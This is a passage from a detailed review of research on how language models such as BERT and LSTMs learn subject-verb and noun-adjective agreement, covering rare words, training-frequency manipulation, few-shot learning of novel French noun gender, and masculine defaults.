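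The reply is therefore a good defence of a model that loses six points, but a weak one if the model falls to chance. Even then, BERT may still have a grammar. Lasri and colleagues point out that some linguists reject a purely abstract grammar and think that speakers store many constructions, some general and some tied to particular words. BERT could work similarly, with a general rule for neighbouring words and patterns more closely tied to particular words for difficult structures.

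### Rare words

Nonce sentences usually combine fairly ordinary words. Another approach is to test the model on words that rarely appeared in its training data. If the model has stored each word's behaviour separately, it should have little information about how these words agree.

White and Arase based their three bands on the estimated frequency of each word form in English. Words in the common band occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words, those in the middle band 0.25 to 1.6 times, and those in the rarest band 0.016 to 0.16 times. Each of the 67 tests has 1,000 pairs per band, such as "The jockeys antagonize this/these reformist". They tested seven base models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, and three versions trained to follow instructions. All ten models are decoder-only, and all the sentences are in English.

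They scored the models in three ways: comparing the probabilities of the two sentences, comparing them again after a line stating that the next sentence was grammatical, and asking the model whether each sentence was acceptable, yes or no. The table gives average accuracies for the first and third methods. The probability columns cover all seven base models, and the yes/no columns omit one that could not do that task.

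| Agreement test | Probability: common words | Probability: rarest words | Yes/no: common words | Yes/no: rarest words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of "himself", "herself", "itself" | 97.4 | 90.1 | 97.9 | 89.4 |
| Number of "himself", "themselves" | 97.8 | 95.2 | 97.7 | 95.0 |
| "This" or "these" with a noun, all tests | 92.5 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Subject and verb, all tests | 83.4 | 85.8 | 92.0 | 94.4 |
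| Subject and verb, attractor in a relative clause | 66.3 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 87.3 |

Accuracy also fell on a few of the tests in these averages. It dropped by 3.3 and 4.4 points on two tests of "this" and "these", and by 2.0 and 3.1 points on two tests of verbs with regular plural subjects. But with yes/no questions, the first two losses were under two points and the other two disappeared, so the losses probably reflect the scoring more than the grammar.

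Among the agreement tests, performance fell most on gender. To choose "himself" over "itself" in "Every opa isn't slicing himself", a model must have learned that an opa is a grandfather, which the form of the word doesn't show. Number is easier because the -s of "jockeys" marks it as plural. People also had more difficulty with rare words. On the kinds of test where the models got worse, three native speakers failed to decide on 15.6% of the pairs with common words and 32.5% of those with the rarest. In over half of the latter cases, they said they didn't know the words.

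English pronouns follow the sex or animacy of what they refer to, so their agreement differs from that of Spanish adjectives. But the same problem would arise with a rare Spanish noun whose ending, like that of "noche", doesn't show its gender.

Rare words made attractors less harmful. White and Arase suggest that common words mislead the models by forming frequent pairs that are wrong in context, such as "sergeants have" in "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has". Replacing "sergeants" with "zombis" makes the wrong pair less frequent. In the rarest band, 86% of the grammatically linked word pairs they checked were absent from a large corpus of American English, compared with 9% in the original BLiMP, yet accuracy over all 67 tests was only 3.7 points lower. The models were presumably trained on far more text than that corpus contains, so some of the pairs may have appeared in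 their training data. Even so, stored combinations seem unlikely to account for most of their accuracy. The models are also much larger than BERT, so BERT may not be as robust to rare words.

Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) included masked models in *LongTail-Swap* and counted words in the models' own training text. They tested eight designs, some masked, some decoder-only and some mixed, and trained each once on 10 million words of English and once on 100 million. The agreement test swaps singular and plural nouns between two sentences. For example, "The strategist analyzes" and "The strategists analyze" become "The strategists analyzes" and "The strategist analyze". Every form then appears once in a correct sentence and once in an incorrect one, which cancels any general preference for the more common form.

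From the most common words to the rarest group, agreement accuracy fell by 12.6 points with the smaller training text and by 7.9 with the larger. These figures are averages across masked models and other types. With the larger text the decline was not steady, and Algayres and colleagues conclude that absolute frequency isn't the main influence on syntactic learning. They suggest that splitting words into tokens may help, since a model that receives "cat" and "s" separately can recognize a plural without having learned the noun. The Spanish noun "noche" has no such token to mark its gender.

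It may matter whether the rare word is the controller (here, the noun) or the target (the verb). *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) found that the frequency of an English noun explained at most 0.1% of the variation in how well BERT and two decoder-only models handled agreement with it. But *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports error rates above 30% on infrequent verbs in nonce sentences.

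### The missing test for gender

Nobody seems to have tested gender the same way, by having a masked model choose between a masculine and a feminine adjective in a nonce sentence with an attractor. The evidence on BERT concerns number agreement in English verbs, and the evidence on gender in unfamiliar phrases comes from LSTMs and mostly concerns articles.

French would suit such a test well. In "Les nuits des cartons sont vertes" (the nights of the boxes are green), the competing form is "verts". Neither "les" nor "des" shows gender, both nouns are plural, and the ending of "nuits" doesn't mark it as feminine. The model would need to have learned that "nuit" is feminine and to identify "nuits" as the noun the adjective describes. Matching the nearest noun or defaulting to the masculine would give the wrong answer. Matching the first noun would still work, so the test would also need sentences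 in which the adjective agrees with the second noun, such as "Les cartons pensent que les nuits sont vertes" (the boxes think that the nights are green).

Good results on both kinds of sentence, with both rare and common adjectives, would be strong evidence that the model follows a gender rule. Results near chance would be harder to interpret without scores from French speakers on the same sentences, because the nonsense itself might cause some of the errors.

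## Changing word frequencies in training and teaching new nouns

Sorting test words by frequency, as did White and Arase, and Algayres and colleagues, can show that models do worse on rare words, but not that rarity is the reason. Tokenizers also split rare words more often, for example, and rare words appear in different kinds of sentences. A rare form also tends to be rarer than its competing form, so the effects of absolute and relative frequency are hard to separate.

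Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, faced the same problem with English passives. English speakers reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting", perhaps because they never come across "last" in the passive, or perhaps because of its meaning, since the meeting does nothing to the hour. Verbs with that kind of meaning are rarely passive, so both explanations fit nearly every real verb. To separate the two explanations, Leong and Linzen edited the training text, trained new models on each version, and found that frequency and meaning each had an independent effect.

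Researchers can use the same method to study agreement, by training a model several times on texts that differ almost only in how often certain word forms occur. If the resulting models' agreement errors differ too much and too regularly to be chance, frequency must have caused the differences.

### Three hypotheses about BERT

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) changed word frequencies in BERT's training data to study English subject-verb agreement. The original BERT was trained partly on a collection of books that is no longer public, so outside researchers can't count its words. Wei and colleagues instead trained their own copies on Wikipedia alone, about 2.3 billion tokens. Training their own copies also let them add verb forms to the vocabulary as whole tokens, so they had to drop fewer verbs than Goldberg did.

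They set out three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | New subject-verb pairs | Rare words | Source of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule follower | no loss | no loss | none |
| Learner of word combinations only | poor | worse | combinations missing from the training text |
| Rule follower with noisy information | little loss | worse | mistakes about whether a word is singular or plural |

The third hypothesis makes its own prediction. If BERT has the rule and only sometimes misjudges a word's number, it should make agreement errors no more often than it misjudges number.

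For natural sentences, Wei and colleagues used 23,298 examples from the Wikipedia collection of Linzen and colleagues. They built the nonce sentences from 56 real ones in which only the subject shows whether the verb should be singular or plural. They replaced the subject and verb in each with any of 200 nouns and 336 verbs, as in "The cities of chaperones play a long history". This gave about 7.5 million sentences, half singular and half plural.

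The table gives error rates in percent. A pair counts as seen if the subject and the verb occurred in the same training sentence. In the unseen pairs, each word still appeared separately in BERT's training data.

| | Natural, seen | Natural, unseen | Nonce, seen | Nonce, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| Always the more common verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
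| Always the more common subject-verb pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |

If BERT only looked up remembered pairs, it would have to guess on unseen ones. It loses only 5.5 points on them in natural sentences and 2.0 in nonce sentences, which is far too little for the second hypothesis to be right. Some of the loss on natural sentences may also come from word rarity instead of novelty, since a pair that never occurs in 2.3 billion tokens is likely to contain a rarer word.

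Attractors reduced accuracy surprisingly little. The nonce error rate was 15.2% in sentences with one attractor and 13.0% with four, whereas Lasri and colleagues found BERT near chance on nonce sentences with attractors. Two differences between the tests probably matter. Wei and colleagues kept the rest of each real sentence, so the words just before the verb were usually familiar. They also used each sentence with both singular and plural subjects, so an intervening noun differed in number from the subject only about half the time.

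BERT did no better with common subject nouns than with rarer ones, as Yu and colleagues had also found. Its error rate did vary with the relative frequency of the verb's two forms. On nonce sentences, the error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the competing form, and 62.5% when the competing form was at least 16 times as common as the correct one. BERT did worst on "longs", where the competing form "long" is 490 times as common, and got it wrong 98.5% of the time.

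These last figures come from BERT's ordinary training text, so they are still correlations and could reflect something other than frequency. For example, "long" is usually an adjective, and the verb doesn't take a direct object (people long *for* things), but nearly all of the test sentences supply one. BERT's avoidance of "longs" may therefore have little to do with the word's frequency.

### Sixty verbs at chosen frequencies

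To isolate the effect of frequency, Wei and colleagues picked 60 verbs whose singular and plural forms each occur at least 10,000 times in Wikipedia. They removed every sentence containing these verbs, then put back only as many as each experiment needed. This changed the size of the training text by less than 1% and barely affected BERT's general ability to fill gaps.

In the first experiment, Wei and colleagues kept the singular and plural forms of each verb equally common and varied only their absolute frequency. They trained a new BERT for each of nine frequencies from 1 to 10,000. The table gives the error rates (%) on nonce sentences for six of these frequencies.

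| Occurrences of each form | Subject-verb pair seen | Subject-verb pair unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 43.7 | 45.1 |
| 30 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| 100 | 20.9 | 23.7 |
| 1,000 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| 10,000 | 15.4 | 14.5 |

After one example of each form, BERT performs at about chance. (The 63.4% is based on only 672 sentences.) Most of the improvement comes between 10 and 100 examples. From 10 examples on, the two columns are nearly the same, so having seen a particular subject and verb together hardly helped once the verb's frequency was fixed. This is stronger evidence against BERT relying on memorized subject-verb pairs than the earlier comparison, in which the unseen pairs may have had rarer verbs.

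In principle, one example is enough, since anyone who reads "All of the dogs dax" can tell that "dax" is a plural verb. BERT's slow learning may be partly due to its vocabulary, which represents "adds" as a single token, with no separate one for the -s. Wei and colleagues leave that question open.

The second experiment varied the relative frequency of each verb's singular and plural forms. For half of the verbs, it kept the plural at a constant 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the singular from 1 to 10,000. For the other half, it did the reverse. This tested a form with a fixed number of training examples as its competing form became more common. When the fixed form occurred 100 times, the competing form ranged from 100 times rarer to 100 times more common.

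As the competing form became more common in training, BERT made more errors on the form whose frequency had not changed and fewer on the competing form. The unchanged form's own training examples cannot explain its extra errors, so relative and absolute frequency are separate causes of BERT's errors on English verbs.

### Missing information and overruled information

Wei and colleagues then used probes to look for the cause of each effect. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a particular property from a model's internal activity.

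The researchers hid the verb in a nonce sentence and trained the first probe to predict from BERT's internal representation of the gap whether the sentence needed a singular or plural verb. The probe could succeed only if BERT had identified the subject and encoded its number. For the second probe, they hid the subject, left the verb visible, and trained the probe to predict the verb's number from the verb's representation. They trained it on other verbs and tested it on the 60, so it could not memorize the answers.

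For absolute frequency, the results fit the third hypothesis well. The verb probe made many errors on rare verb forms and few on common ones. The subject probe was equally accurate throughout, as expected, because the verb's frequency doesn't change the subject. The two probes' combined errors came close to BERT's actual error rate. BERT seems to fail on rare verb forms because it hasn't learned whether they are singular or plural, so it can't apply an agreement rule to them.

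Raising the frequency of the competing verb form relative to the correct one sharply increased BERT's agreement errors but did not make the verb probe any less accurate. BERT still encoded the verb's number even when it gave the more common form the higher probability.

This is hard to explain if agreement depends only on a rule and on the number of each word. Such a system would make errors only when it misjudged a word's number, and the probe shows no increase in misjudgments. Something specific to the individual verb must also be influencing the choice. Wei and colleagues suggest that either BERT has the rule but a strong preference for the common form overrides it, or BERT has no rule for these verbs. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

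The first possibility is less strange than it sounds. If a model isn't certain of the subject's number, frequency is relevant even when its rule is perfect. If singular and plural verbs are about equally common overall, the best estimate is:

odds of the singular form = odds that the subject is singular × (frequency of the singular form / frequency of the plural form)

Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to the subject being singular, or odds of 19 to 1. If the verb's plural form is 100 times as common as its singular form, the odds become 19 to 100, and the plural becomes more probable. If the incorrect form is 16 times as common, the model must assign more than 94% probability to the subject's correct number to favor the correct form. The model has the agreement rule and encodes the number of both verb forms, but it fails the two-form test because it is slightly uncertain about the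 subject.

The second experiment is therefore good evidence against a rule that alone determines BERT's predictions, but much weaker evidence against a rule that BERT combines with word frequency. A follow-up could test for such a combination by adding clues to the subject's number, such as "these" or a second verb. The effect of relative frequency should shrink as clues accumulate if BERT combines the two, but change little if BERT has no rule and favours the more common form.

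Networks can also develop information about individual words that they don't need. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, trained small networks on artificial languages and split the networks' internal representations into a part for the word, a part for its class, and a part specific to that word in that class. In some languages, the word and its class together determined everything, so the third part was useless. One common type of network still developed a small third part in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A preference tied to one verb is therefore compatible with a general category of singular verbs.

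### Word pairs as a way of learning the rule

Remembered word pairs and rules might work together. Hobbs and McCoy (2026) argue in *Collocational bootstrapping* that common pairs help a model discover which noun a verb agrees with. In "the dog on the couch barks", both nouns are singular, so the sentence fits both the correct rule and "match the nearest noun". But "barks" occurs with "dog" far more often than with "couch", which suggests that it belongs with "dog".

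They tested this on small decoder-only models, each trained on 9,600 artificial English sentences. All the nouns in a training sentence had the same number, so no sentence could show directly which noun the verb agreed with. The training sets differed in how predictable each verb's subject was. Each verb had 30 possible subjects, and the probability of its r-th most common subject was proportional to 1/r^α. At α = 0, all 30 are equally likely. At α = 1.4, the most common one accounts for about 40% of the verb's uses, and at α = 3 for over 80%.

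| Test sentences | α near 0 | α about 1.4 | High α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs, no attractors | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| New pairs, no attractors | high | high | lower |
| Familiar pairs, attractors | poor | high | near 100% |
| New pairs, attractors | poor | near 100% | poor |

When subjects were unpredictable, the models learned the categories of singular and plural but not which noun to match. When subjects were very predictable, the models found the right noun but tied each verb to a few particular subjects. They handled new pairs and attractors together only when predictability was between these extremes. Hobbs and McCoy also measured speech that adults direct at English-speaking children, and the best fit was α = 1.43. They are cautious about interpreting the match because their artificial sentences are so simple.

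If models learn a rule through common pairs, we would expect a model to be sensitive to those pairs whether or not it has learned the rule, so a frequency effect wouldn't show whether it has. But Hobbs and McCoy varied how predictable the subject was, not how common the verb forms were, so their results neither confirm nor correct those of Wei and colleagues.

A later paper, *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), did vary competing forms, though not for agreement. It studied English verbs that allow, or nearly allow, two constructions, as in "give the library a book" and "give a book to the library". GPT-2, a decoder-only model, was trained further on text in which one construction was three times as common as before. Tripling the conventional construction had about two and a half times the effect of tripling the unconventional one. If only frequency mattered, the two effects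 should have been about the same size. The effect of a competing form may therefore depend on more than its frequency, and it would be worth checking whether this also holds for verb and adjective endings.

### A French noun made from two others

The other way to control a model's experience of a word is to teach it a new word, so that everything it learns about that word comes from examples the researchers chose. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning of novel noun gender* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2024) does this for French gender, which suits the purpose because the gender of a word for a thing can't be worked out from its meaning.

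They trained an LSTM and a decoder-only transformer on 80 million words of French Wikipedia. Both models represent each word as a long list of numbers, called its embedding. To make a new noun, Sukumaran and colleagues took two nouns with similar meanings and opposite genders, such as feminine "bague" (ring) and masculine "bracelet", and averaged their embeddings:

new noun = 0.5 × "bague" + 0.5 × "bracelet"

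The resulting noun means something like a piece of jewellery, and its gender is uncertain. The researchers made 20 of these nouns. Few were perfectly balanced between the genders, so they chose ten that the model initially treated as feminine and ten that it treated as masculine. They then taught the model each noun as feminine and as masculine in separate trials.

The lesson was a single update, based on one to ten example sentences, that changed only the model's embeddings. The test then used a different kind of agreement from the lesson. The table shows the LSTM's accuracy in percent after one example for each of the four conditions.

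| | Lesson | Test | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | article: "j'ai vu le/la ___" (I saw the ___) | adjective: "je ne vois pas de ___ vert/verte" (I don't see a green ___) | 96.5 | 82.4 |
| B | article, as in A | participle: "je ne vois pas de ___ fixé/fixée" (I don't see a fixed ___) | 97.5 | 90.6 |
| C | adjective: "je vois l'___ noir/noire" (I see the black ___) | relative pronoun: "je vois l'___ sur lequel/laquelle" (I see the ___ on which) | 94.9 | 94.3 |
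| D | participle: "je vois l'___ brisé/brisée" (I see the broken ___) | relative pronoun, as in C | 92.5 | 95.6 |

The article "l'" replaces both "le" and "la" before a vowel, and "de" is the same for both genders, so neither shows the noun's gender. In condition A, the model therefore can't copy the gender of a neighbouring word in the test sentence. It can't have stored the phrase either, since the noun didn't exist during the main training. The model can only get "verte" from the change that "la" caused in the embeddings one step earlier. The LSTM gets over 80% of these right, which is some of the best evidence that a network can carry gender from one kind of agreement to another.

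The transformer learned more slowly, which Sukumaran and colleagues attribute to the size of the update they chose. After an article lesson, its accuracy rose over the first five examples to 98.0% for masculine nouns and 88.6% for feminine ones. In conditions C and D, its accuracy averaged about 94% after five examples.

One weakness is how Sukumaran and colleagues made the new nouns. An average of "bague" (ring) and "bracelet" is close to both, and teaching the model that the new noun is feminine may only move it nearer to "bague". The model could then treat the new noun as it treats "bague", without using a general category of feminine nouns. The researchers also meant the test sentences to contain no attractors, so the results show that the models learned a noun's gender, but not that they can find the right noun when attractors are present.

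### The gap between masculine and feminine

The LSTM does worse on feminine nouns than on masculine ones by 14.1 points in condition A, 6.9 in B and 0.6 in C, but better by 3.1 points in D. A constant bias toward the masculine would not produce this pattern.

Part of the gap in condition A comes from long test sentences. Up to six words separated the noun from the adjective, and on the longest sentences the LSTM's accuracy dropped by more than 10 points in feminine trials but not at all in masculine ones. The words in between were meant to be neutral, but one phrase, "en ce moment" (at the moment), contains the masculine noun "moment", which is an attractor when the new noun is feminine. This can't be the whole explanation, because condition B used the same phrase and its accuracy held up.

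The gap also appears with nouns the models saw in training. Sukumaran and colleagues tested 20 masculine and 20 feminine French nouns that each appeared at least 50 times in the training text. The LSTM scored 96.4% overall and the transformer 91.6%, and both were a little over four points worse on the feminine nouns. Noun frequency doesn't explain this difference, because the two groups had similar frequencies. The researchers also matched the adjectives and participles for frequency. That leaves broader influences, such as the larger number of masculine nouns in French.

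### What changed in the embeddings

To see how the models had learned, Sukumaran and colleagues measured which embeddings changed most. In the LSTM, the largest changes were to the embeddings of the new noun and the words in the example sentences. In the transformer, the embedding of "le" also changed substantially, even when the new noun was feminine and the example sentences did not contain "le". The embedding of "la" did not change in this way, although "la" is even more common in the training text.

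They take this as a sign that the transformer may not treat gender as a property of the noun. It may instead loosely group nouns, articles and adjectives that occur together, and adjust several members of the group at once. Another possible explanation is that both models use the same embeddings to read and predict words, and each update to a model lowers the scores of incorrect words that it had scored as likely. "Le" is likely after "je vois", so it would change whenever another word followed. But "la" should also be likely there, and the LSTM shares its embeddings in the same way without showing the pattern, so this explains at most part of the result.

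The new noun's embedding moved as expected. Along the line between the two original nouns, feminine training examples pushed it toward the feminine noun and masculine examples pushed it toward the masculine one, while examples that showed no gender hardly moved it. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest updating only the new noun's embedding as a next step, but they did not try it. If feminine agreement persisted, the embedding would be enough to carry the noun's gender.

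Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, have since done this for English number. They used two models that accept images as well as text. Each new noun had a singular and a plural embedding, both starting as random noise and so not resembling any particular noun. In one version of the training, the singular and plural had the same captions, such as "Look at the ___", and only the picture showed whether there was one creature or several.

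The models still chose the right verb more often than chance, even with three attractors between the subject and the verb. They were less accurate than with familiar nouns, and accuracy fell as attractors were added, but it was above chance both for nouns learned from pictures and for nouns learned from informative sentences. Studdiford and Misra conclude that a model can show frequency effects and still have an abstract category of number. That conclusion is hard to dispute for number, but pictures can't teach a model the gender of most French or Spanish nouns, because a picture of a door can't show that "puerta" is feminine.

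Masked models have done worse with new words. In *This is a BERT. Now there are several of them*, Haley (2020) found that many BERT models could not reliably tell whether a new word was singular or plural. It's unclear how much of the difference comes from the type of model and how much from the way the researchers introduced the words.

### French speakers on the same task

Sukumaran and colleagues gave a similar task to 25 native French speakers. Participants saw an invented noun, such as "sounale" or "bicatique", in an example sentence that stayed on the screen while they completed another sentence that needed agreement. They were right 98.1% of the time on familiar nouns.

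On invented nouns whose endings don't suggest a gender, they did worse than the models had. They scored above 75% in most conditions, but with feminine nouns and relative pronouns they scored only 62.9% after an adjective (condition C) and 52.8% after a participle (condition D). Each of these figures comes from at most 50 answers, and fewer after the researchers excluded completions of the wrong type.

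People and models share a masculine bias, as Sukumaran and colleagues point out, but it appears in different places. The LSTM's gap was largest when it learned from articles and nearly absent or reversed when it learned from adjectives and participles, where people had the most trouble with the feminine. Pronunciation may explain some of this. "Brisé" and "brisée" sound the same, as do "noir" and "noire", so a reader who hears the sentence internally could easily miss the only clue, whereas the models receive "brisée" as a different token. The human results are a reason not to expect perfect learning from one example, but they don't show that the models' bias has the same cause as people's.

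### Frequency of adjective forms

Wei and colleagues changed the frequencies of English verbs in a masked model's training text, but English verbs don't mark gender. Sukumaran and colleagues tested gender agreement, but they used models that read from left to right and matched the frequencies of adjectives instead of varying them. Neither study changed how often the masculine and feminine forms of an adjective occur in a masked model's training text.

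No later study seems to have done it either. Hobbs and McCoy name gender agreement between adjectives and nouns as a topic for future work. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on different texts, including some in French and German. It sorts the test words by their frequency in each text, but covers only number agreement on verbs.

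Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, came closer in one respect, since they trained a Dutch BERT from scratch to study gender. They found that in sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" (she is a plumber), "zij" often did not move BERT's representation of the plumber toward the female side. But they studied the gender of people, not the form of an adjective, and they did not change the imbalances in the training text.

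The missing experiment would be fairly simple in Spanish. Researchers would choose adjectives whose masculine and feminine forms are both common, remove every sentence that contains them from the training data, and put sentences back in chosen proportions, from mostly masculine to mostly feminine. They would need to keep a similar range of nouns in each version, or the nouns that appear with the adjectives would change along with the frequency of each form. The test sentences could use nouns like "noche", whose endings don't show their gender.

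The effect might well be smaller than for English verbs. Wei and colleagues tested frequency ratios of up to 100 to 1 between verb forms, whereas the two forms of an ordinary Spanish adjective are probably much closer in frequency. If one form were four times as common as the other, a model following the formula above would choose the rarer form whenever it gave the matching gender a probability above 80%.

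The versions in which the feminine form is far more common would be the most informative. If the model then wrongly used feminine forms with masculine nouns, the frequency of the individual forms would be the cause. If its mistakes still favoured the masculine, it would have a general preference that the counts for those adjectives can't explain.

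## Why accuracy can differ between masculine and feminine forms

When a model's agreement is more accurate in one gender, that gender is usually the masculine. Sukumaran and colleagues found a four-point advantage for familiar masculine nouns in French, which grew to 7.4 points in their LSTM when six words separated the noun from the adjective. Garcia and Crespo-Otero found a difference of 0.03 in both Portuguese and Galician, but accuracy was higher for the masculine in one language and for the feminine in the other.

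Few tests of masked models report the two genders separately. *MarIA* lists the models' top guesses for "Juana se dejó el libro en el coche porque es muy ___ con sus cosas" (Juana left the book in the car because she is very ___ with her things). The smaller RoBERTa-BNE ranks the feminine "cuidadosa" (careful) first, while BETO ranks the masculine "cuidadoso" first. BETO may have defaulted to the masculine, or the masculine nouns "libro" and "coche" may have caused the error.

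The direction of the difference also varied between models in *MASIVE* (2024), which tested how well models guess the emotion words that Spanish writers used. A version of mT5, which fills gaps using the text on both sides, was more accurate on feminine adjectives than masculine ones. Llama-3 and Mixtral, which are decoder-only, were most accurate on masculine adjectives. But a model could fail this test by guessing the wrong emotion, so the test doesn't measure agreement alone.

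### Four possible causes

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Masculine adjective forms are more common | Feminine accuracy is lower for adjectives used mostly in the masculine, and masculine accuracy is lower for adjectives used mostly in the feminine |
| The model has a general masculine default | Feminine accuracy is lower for all adjectives, especially when little else in the sentence shows the gender |
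| Tokenizers split feminine forms into more pieces | Feminine accuracy is lower only where the feminine form has more tokens |
| The model has learned stereotypes about occupations | The gap depends on the occupation, and disappears for things |

Several of these causes could affect the same model. In Spanish, French and Portuguese, they mostly change accuracy in the same direction, which makes their effects hard to separate.

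German adjectives may be more helpful, because the feminine "gelbe" (yellow) has more uses than the masculine "gelber". It also follows the definite article in singular subjects of any gender and appears in plurals such as "gelbe Karten" (yellow cards), so it's probably the more common form. It's also shorter. Frequency should push a German model toward "gelbe", while a masculine default should push it toward "gelber". Nobody seems to have made this comparison with a masked model.

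### How much more common the masculine is

The table gives the masculine share of the words that annotators marked for gender, mostly in newspaper text. The Spanish counts come from Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*, and the French and Portuguese counts come from the same project.

| | Spanish | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 54% | 58% | 54% |
| Adjectives | 58% (14,392 of 24,700) | 55% (18,899 of 34,368) | 54% (6,125 of 11,338) |
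| Participles classed as verbs | 93% | 72% | 59% |

The adjective figures aren't quite comparable. The Spanish annotators left out adjectives like "grande", which have one form for both genders, but the French and Portuguese annotators gave nearly every adjective a gender, so only the Spanish figure is close to a count of visibly masculine and feminine forms.

Masculine forms of Spanish adjectives outnumber feminine forms by about 1.4 to 1. The imbalance is much larger for participles, which make up about 27% of the gender-marked adjectives, because they always end in -o after "haber" (to have). For example, "abierto" is the masculine form of "open", but it also appears in "ha abierto la puerta" (she has opened the door), where the -o doesn't mark gender. If participles used as adjectives have the same 1.4 to 1 ratio, counting their verbal uses raises it to about 2.7 to 1. The frequency explanation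 therefore predicts a wider accuracy gap between "abierto" and "abierta" than between "rojo" and "roja" (red).

As with English verb forms, the relative frequency of the two forms multiplies the odds from the noun. Suppose an adjective's masculine form is eight times as common as its feminine form. The feminine form is then more likely only if the model's odds for a feminine noun exceed 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. At 95%, or 19 to 1, the feminine form is 2.4 times as likely as the masculine, but at 85% the masculine form is more likely.

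In a masculine sentence, the same model could be 85% sure that the noun is feminine and still choose the correct form. Uncertainty about the noun would therefore cause errors almost entirely in feminine sentences. But at the average Spanish ratio of 1.4 masculine forms to 1 feminine, the model needs to be only 58% sure that the noun is feminine to choose the feminine form. Frequency should cause few errors on typical adjectives and many on those with one form much more common than the other, especially when an attractor makes the model less certain.

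Word frequency can't be the only cause in French, where Sukumaran and colleagues found an accuracy gap even with frequency-matched adjectives and participles. They point out that speakers of colloquial French often leave adjectives and participles in the masculine singular where the rule calls for another form, and that the training text probably reflects this. But their models learned from Wikipedia, which presumably contains less of this usage than everyday conversation.

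### Finding a default inside an English model

A default form is the form a model predicts when it has little evidence for any other. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) looked for a default form inside the English LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues.

Besides the weights that it applies to its input, this network has intercepts, which are constants that it adds to its calculations whatever the sentence is. Some are internal, and others directly raise or lower the score of each word in the vocabulary. Jumelet and colleagues used a method called contextual decomposition, which divides a word's score like this:

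score = part from the chosen phrase + part from everything else + the word's output intercept

The method splits the network's internal state into two parts when the network reads the first word, and tracks both parts at every later step. Because the network often multiplies quantities together, the researchers need a rule for assigning each product to one of the parts. By varying that rule, they could test which verb form would score higher if only the subject contributed, or only the internal intercepts. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct form would score higher.

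| Subject | Attractor | Full model | Subject's part only | Internal intercepts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | none | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 |
| Plural | none | 100 | 100 | 32.7 |
| Singular | plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| Plural | singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 |

The network's internal intercepts strongly favour singular verbs. A plural subject provides enough evidence by itself to produce a plural verb, but a correct singular verb often depends on this default as well as on the subject. A correct singular verb is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than a correct plural one. If a Spanish model has a masculine default, its correct masculine adjectives are likewise weaker evidence of agreement than its correct feminine ones.

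Jumelet and colleagues tested pronouns in sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she". The output intercept is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". The difference of 1.66 multiplies the odds of "he" by about 5.3, which is not far from the ratio of the two words in the training text, where "he" was nearly four times as common. Even without the output intercept, the internal intercepts also favoured "he" in at least 92% of sentences.

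Frequency doesn't seem to explain the singular default. The plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text as the singular forms. The output intercepts were accordingly higher for plurals on average, but the internal intercepts favoured the singular. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that a default doesn't directly follow training frequency.

That conclusion may depend on which uses of a form are counted. The plural form of an English verb is also its infinitive, so a count of "greet" would include "to greet" and "will greet", where the subject's number makes no difference. The singular may be more common where the model has to choose between the two forms, as it was in the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected. The network could have learned both defaults from frequency if it tracks how often a form occurs in each position. In Spanish,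 "abierto" after "ha" would then matter less than "abierto" after "está" (is), and the 2.7 to 1 ratio would exaggerate the imbalance.

### Mixed pairs of nouns in French

French grammar gives the masculine some extra uses. When "et" (and) joins a masculine noun and a feminine one, the adjective is masculine, as in "Les recettes et les coûts sont importants" (the revenues and the costs are large). In the French treebank that An, Qian and colleagues examined for *Representation of Constituents in Neural Language Models*, 19 of the 20 mixed pairs had masculine agreement, and the exception had its feminine noun last. The treebank had only 74 pairs of any kind joined by "et", so in this text at least they hardly affect the overall frequencies.

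An and colleagues then measured how strongly models preferred the masculine adjective:

masculine preference = log₂(p(masculine form) / p(feminine form))

A value of 1 means that the masculine is twice as probable, and a negative value means that the model prefers the feminine. As in the test of single nouns, only one LSTM responded to gender. It had learned from about 138 million words of web text, while the other models had only half a million. Two of the small models leaned toward the masculine after every kind of pair joined by "et", though not significantly. One would expect this from a model that has learned which form is more common but not how to choose between them.

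The large LSTM gave these results on 24 sets of sentences:

| Subject | Correct adjective | Model's preference |
|---|---|---|
| les prix et les coûts (masculine, masculine) | masculine | masculine |
| les recettes et les coûts (feminine, masculine) | masculine | masculine |
| les prix et les dépenses (masculine, feminine) | masculine | neither |
| les recettes et les dépenses (feminine, feminine) | feminine | feminine |

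"Les" doesn't show gender, so the model must have taken it from the nouns. After "les prix et les dépenses" (the prices and the expenses), the rule for mixed pairs and a masculine default both favour the masculine, but the feminine noun next to the verb offset both. Any masculine default in this LSTM must therefore be fairly weak. An and colleagues think the models add up the features of both nouns and give the later one more weight. Replacing "et" with "ou" (or) made no clear difference, even though "ou" allows either gender for a mixed pair.

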